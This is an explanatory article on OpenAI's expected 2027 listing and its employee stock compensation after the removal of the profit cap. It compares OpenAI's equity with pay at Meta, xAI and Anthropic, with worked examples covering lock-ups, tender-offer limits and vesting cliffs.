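As of early December 2026, OpenAI had no public listing date. When it announced its confidential filing in June, it said it had made no final decision on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Later that month, according to CTech, The New York Times reported that OpenAI was considering a delay because technology stocks were volatile.

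Executives have since pointed to 2027 for a listing. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told staff on 19 August that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner (PYMNTS, 2026, *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027*). Altman ruled out 2026 the following month. With public alarm about AI safety rising, he said it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In November Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). On 1 December EconoTimes gave a narrower window, the first half of 2027, which OpenAI has not publicly confirmed.

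Garfinkle doubted that safety was the whole explanation, and OpenAI's difficulty in raising money at a $1.4 trillion valuation gives that doubt some support. Another reason to list is that it could raise tens of billions of dollars for training and running models, according to reporting by The Information that 金融界 relays. OpenAI also had an earlier incentive, because $35 billion of the $50 billion that Amazon promised in the March round depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). That incentive no longer applies, since Amazon had completed the whole investment by 1 August, according to Wallstreetcn, the Chinese news site that published 李's article.

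Employees may not be able to sell on the first day of trading. Companies going public usually agree with their banks on a lock-up, which bars existing holders from selling, commonly for 180 days. OpenAI has not published lock-up terms. If it listed on 30 June 2027 with a 180-day lock-up, employees would have to wait until 27 December to sell, unless the agreement let them sell some shares earlier.

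A listing could also bring employees a large tax bill. Many private companies deliver RSU shares only after a listing, so that employees don't owe tax on stock they can't sell. If OpenAI's RSUs have that condition, several years of grants could become taxable wages at once. Companies usually withhold some of the shares to cover the tax, which would leave employees with fewer shares to sell when the lock-up ends.

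## How the stock compares with rival pay

Two equity offers that employers each value at $2 million can turn out very differently, depending on whether the equity's value is capped, how likely the company is to do badly, and when the employee can sell. The conversion removed the cap on OpenAI's equity, but the stock still does not trade on an exchange. Meta's does, and Anthropic's has since November 2026.

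### One $2 million grant in three forms

Suppose an employee has fully earned a $2 million grant, and the company's value then rises fifteenfold before falling by half. OpenAI's valuation has already risen by about that much, from $86 billion in the February 2024 staff sale to $1.25 trillion in November 2026, or 14.5 times. The table excludes tax and dilution, and applies the reported tenfold cap to the capped unit. It assumes the private company holds one tender offer, at the peak, and lets each person sell up to $10 million, which was OpenAI's limit in late 2024.

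| | Capped unit | Uncapped private share | Listed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the grant at the peak | At most $20 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Most the holder can sell at the peak | $10 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| Value of the remainder after the fall | $7.5 million | $10 million | None left |
| Total | $17.5 million | $20 million | $30 million |

Someone who sold nothing would end with $15 million in every case, because 7.5 times the original value is below the cap. For someone who sold as much as possible at the peak, the cap would cost $2.5 million and the limit on sales would cost $10 million. If the limit were $30 million, as in October 2025, the private shareholder could sell everything and end with as much as the shareholder in the listed company. Without a tender offer before the price fell, the private shareholder would end with $15 million.

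Employees with listed stock can sell a little after each vesting date, which makes them less dependent on any one price. They still can't count on selling at the peak, and listed companies restrict when staff may trade.

A fifteenfold rise is also much less likely from today's valuations. Anthropic went public at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). Fifteen times that is $22.5 trillion, more than four times the value of Apple. People who join OpenAI or Anthropic now therefore get stock that is more like Meta's than what early employees got, with less chance of an enormous gain and probably less chance of losing everything.

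### How much stock OpenAI pays

OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, or about $6 billion across roughly 4,000 staff. These figures come from a Wall Street Journal article by Berber Jin and colleagues, which Low (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Tech Startup In History*.

The Journal took OpenAI's numbers from projections that the company showed investors in summer 2025. It compared them with data from the pay research firm Equilar on 18 large technology companies that had gone public since 2000. For each of these, it used stock compensation in the last full year before listing, converted to 2025 dollars. OpenAI's average was about 34 times the average for those companies, which implies that they paid about $44,000 per employee. OpenAI's average was also more than seven times what Google paid in 2003. NCEO's *OpenAI Sets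 Record for Employee Stock Compensation* lowers the Google multiple to about 4.5 to allow for inflation, but the Journal had already made that adjustment.

OpenAI's stock compensation was 46% of its projected 2025 revenue, compared with an average of about 6% for the other companies. Palantir's was 33% before its listing, Google's 15% and Facebook's 6%. The 6% average probably understates what some of those companies had promised. Uber and Airbnb, for example, had granted many RSUs that delivered no shares until a listing, and under US accounting rules companies generally don't record the cost of such grants until then. Counting those grants would narrow the gap between OpenAI and the rest, but probably not close it.

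The projection fits OpenAI's known results. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) first reported audited accounts showing 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, and 46.2% of that is $6.04 billion. But neither that article nor *OpenAI’s financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses* (Edwards, 2026) gives a separate figure for stock compensation, so the $6 billion is still an estimate made partway through the year. No figure for 2026 appears to be public, but OpenAI's S-1 should contain one when the company releases it.

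Stock compensation was even larger relative to the business in 2024, when it rose more than fivefold to $4.4 billion, or 119% of revenue, The Information reported. OpenAI told investors that it expected the proportion to fall below 10% by the end of the decade, because revenue would grow faster than stock pay.

Press accounts disagree about how fast OpenAI's stock compensation will grow. The Journal wrote that OpenAI expected it to increase by "about $3 billion annually through 2030", and The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* also describes this as a yearly rise. CTech describes a total rise of $3 billion by 2030. Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants* describes spending of $3 billion a year, which can't be right unless OpenAI planned to halve its stock pay.

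The $3 billion is best read as a yearly rise, because the other outlets were summarising the Journal, whose wording is clear. CTech also appears to have mistaken the number of companies in the sample, 18, for a multiple of the other companies' average. If stock compensation rose by $3 billion a year from $6 billion, it would reach about $21 billion in 2030, and OpenAI would need more than $210 billion in revenue to keep it below 10% of revenue.

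The $1.5 million average is a poor guide to what a typical employee receives. If 400 of the 4,000 staff received $10 million each, the other 3,600 would average about $560,000. OpenAI has not published the real distribution, but it is probably very uneven. Research scientists at a late-stage start-up can receive grants of $2 million to $4 million, according to a Menlo Ventures investor quoted in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). OpenAI also employs many people in jobs that employers compete less to fill.

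### The cost to other shareholders

The Journal wrote that these awards were adding to OpenAI's operating losses and diluting its shareholders "at a rapid clip", and Quartz made the same two points. Those shareholders include OpenAI's own staff.

How serious this is depends on the valuation. Stock worth $6 billion is 1.2% of a company valued at $500 billion. But companies normally record a grant at its value on the day they make it and spread the cost over the vesting period, so some of the $6 billion was stock OpenAI had granted at much lower prices. If it had made all the grants at its October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, they would have equaled 3.8% of the company.

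If new grants cost $9 billion in 2026 and $3 billion more each year after that, the $50 billion pool that OpenAI reserved for staff would run out during 2029. The pool consists of shares, so it lasts longer if the share price rises, and OpenAI's valuation has more than doubled since it reserved them.

Paying in stock saves cash, which matters to a company losing as much as OpenAI. But the saving was partly temporary, because OpenAI spent about $7 billion on a buyback in August 2026, more than the estimated value of all its stock compensation in 2025.

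### What rivals offer

In summer 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began offering senior researchers at rival companies packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases $1 billion. Meta hired more than 20 people from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, according to the Journal. Meta's stock trades publicly, so these recruits did not have to wait for a tender offer or rely on a private valuation.

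Meta's recruits had to stay to collect their full packages. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that a researcher whom Meta had recruited on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion left in September 2026, after a year. On an ordinary four-year vesting schedule, someone with a $1 billion package who leaves after a year keeps about $250 million, although packages that large often have their own terms.

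xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also shortened the initial wait before new employees' equity vests in summer 2025. SpaceX owns xAI, as *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* notes, and SpaceX went public in June 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. xAI can therefore now pay its staff in its parent's listed stock.

Anthropic is the closest comparison because it is also an AI developer organised as a public benefit corporation. Its staff held conventional stock options and RSUs, without a profit cap. In February 2026 the company was planning a tender offer at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). By the November listing it was worth more than four times that, so employees who sold at $350 billion gave up a large gain.

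Anthropic's stock began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined equity of its roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) explains that this total multiplies about 1.77 billion shares under options and 1.03 billion under RSUs by the $83 listing price. Employees could not spend the full value of the options, which make up nearly two-thirds of the total, because they must still pay for those shares. The total also leaves out shares that staff already owned outright. As at OpenAI, holdings varied widely, and at least 400 early employees had $100 million or more.

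Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. If the price held steady, someone with $10 million of stock could sell $1 million immediately and $3.5 million a few months later. OpenAI allowed much larger sales in October 2025, but its employees do not know when they can next sell.

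Judging by its accounts, Anthropic spends less on pay than OpenAI did. Kabir reported that Anthropic recorded $1.7 billion of employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month. Over a year that would be about $1.28 million each, less than OpenAI's 2025 average for stock alone. The quarter's compensation was also only about 15% of Anthropic's average quarterly revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But if some of Anthropic's RSUs depended on the listing, the accounts would not yet have included their cost, and the true gap would be smaller.

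An offer from either OpenAI or Anthropic gives a recruit money but very little control. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters but have no economic value. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters.

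### Faster vesting and bonuses

In April 2025, OpenAI cut the vesting cliff for new employees from the usual 12 months to six, and in December it told staff it was ending the cliff, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff the change was meant to encourage new employees to take risks.

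With a $2 million grant that vests monthly over four years, someone who left after seven months would have received nothing under the old rule and about $292,000 under the six-month cliff. Someone who leaves after three months now keeps $125,000, but would have received nothing under either cliff.

Removing the one-year vesting cliff makes an offer more attractive but gives a new employee less reason to stay. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, notes that start-ups have for decades used the cliff to retain staff. He infers that OpenAI is more worried about failing to hire someone than about a recruit leaving after six months with a lot of money. Walker adds that OpenAI's equity is easier to sell than most start-up equity. That is true for long-serving staff, but new employees must hold their equity for two years before selling, if OpenAI still applies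 that rule.

In August 2025, after Meta's recruiting drive, OpenAI gave some existing research and engineering staff one-time bonuses, which for some were worth millions of dollars. TechSpot describes them as retention bonuses.

### Whether the conversion helped

OpenAI has argued since 2019 that it needs to offer start-up-like equity to attract staff, and replacing capped units with ordinary stock fits that argument. A recruit can compare ordinary stock with a rival's offer without estimating how much a cap might reduce the payout.

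The cap mattered little to new recruits, because someone who joined at the $500 billion valuation would have reached a tenfold cap only when OpenAI was worth about $5 trillion.

Removing the cap did more to retain people who joined earlier. For example, a $1 million grant made in April 2023, at the $27 billion valuation, was worth about $14 million at the conversion after allowing for the Foundation's larger stake. About 37.5% of it had not yet vested. That part was worth about $5.25 million without the cap and at most $3.75 million with it, so an employee who left would give up at least $1.5 million more. Stock that had already vested gave no such reason to stay, because employees keep it when they leave.

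These effects are hard to separate from other changes in 2025. OpenAI announced the end of the cap in May, before Meta's recruiting drive, and more than 20 people still left for Meta. The bonuses followed in August, the $6.6 billion staff sale in October and the end of the cliff in December. Pay for AI engineers also rose by more than 30% across the start-up market in the year to December, according to Walker. A fair test would compare departures and accepted offers before and after the conversion among people with similar grants. The 20-odd departures to Meta are too few and too unusual for that comparison.

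OpenAI ended the vesting cliff only six weeks after the conversion, which suggests that it did not expect ordinary stock to be enough. Since then, SpaceX and Anthropic have gone public, joining Meta, Microsoft and Google among the rivals that can pay in listed shares. The conversion may help hiring most by allowing OpenAI to do the same.
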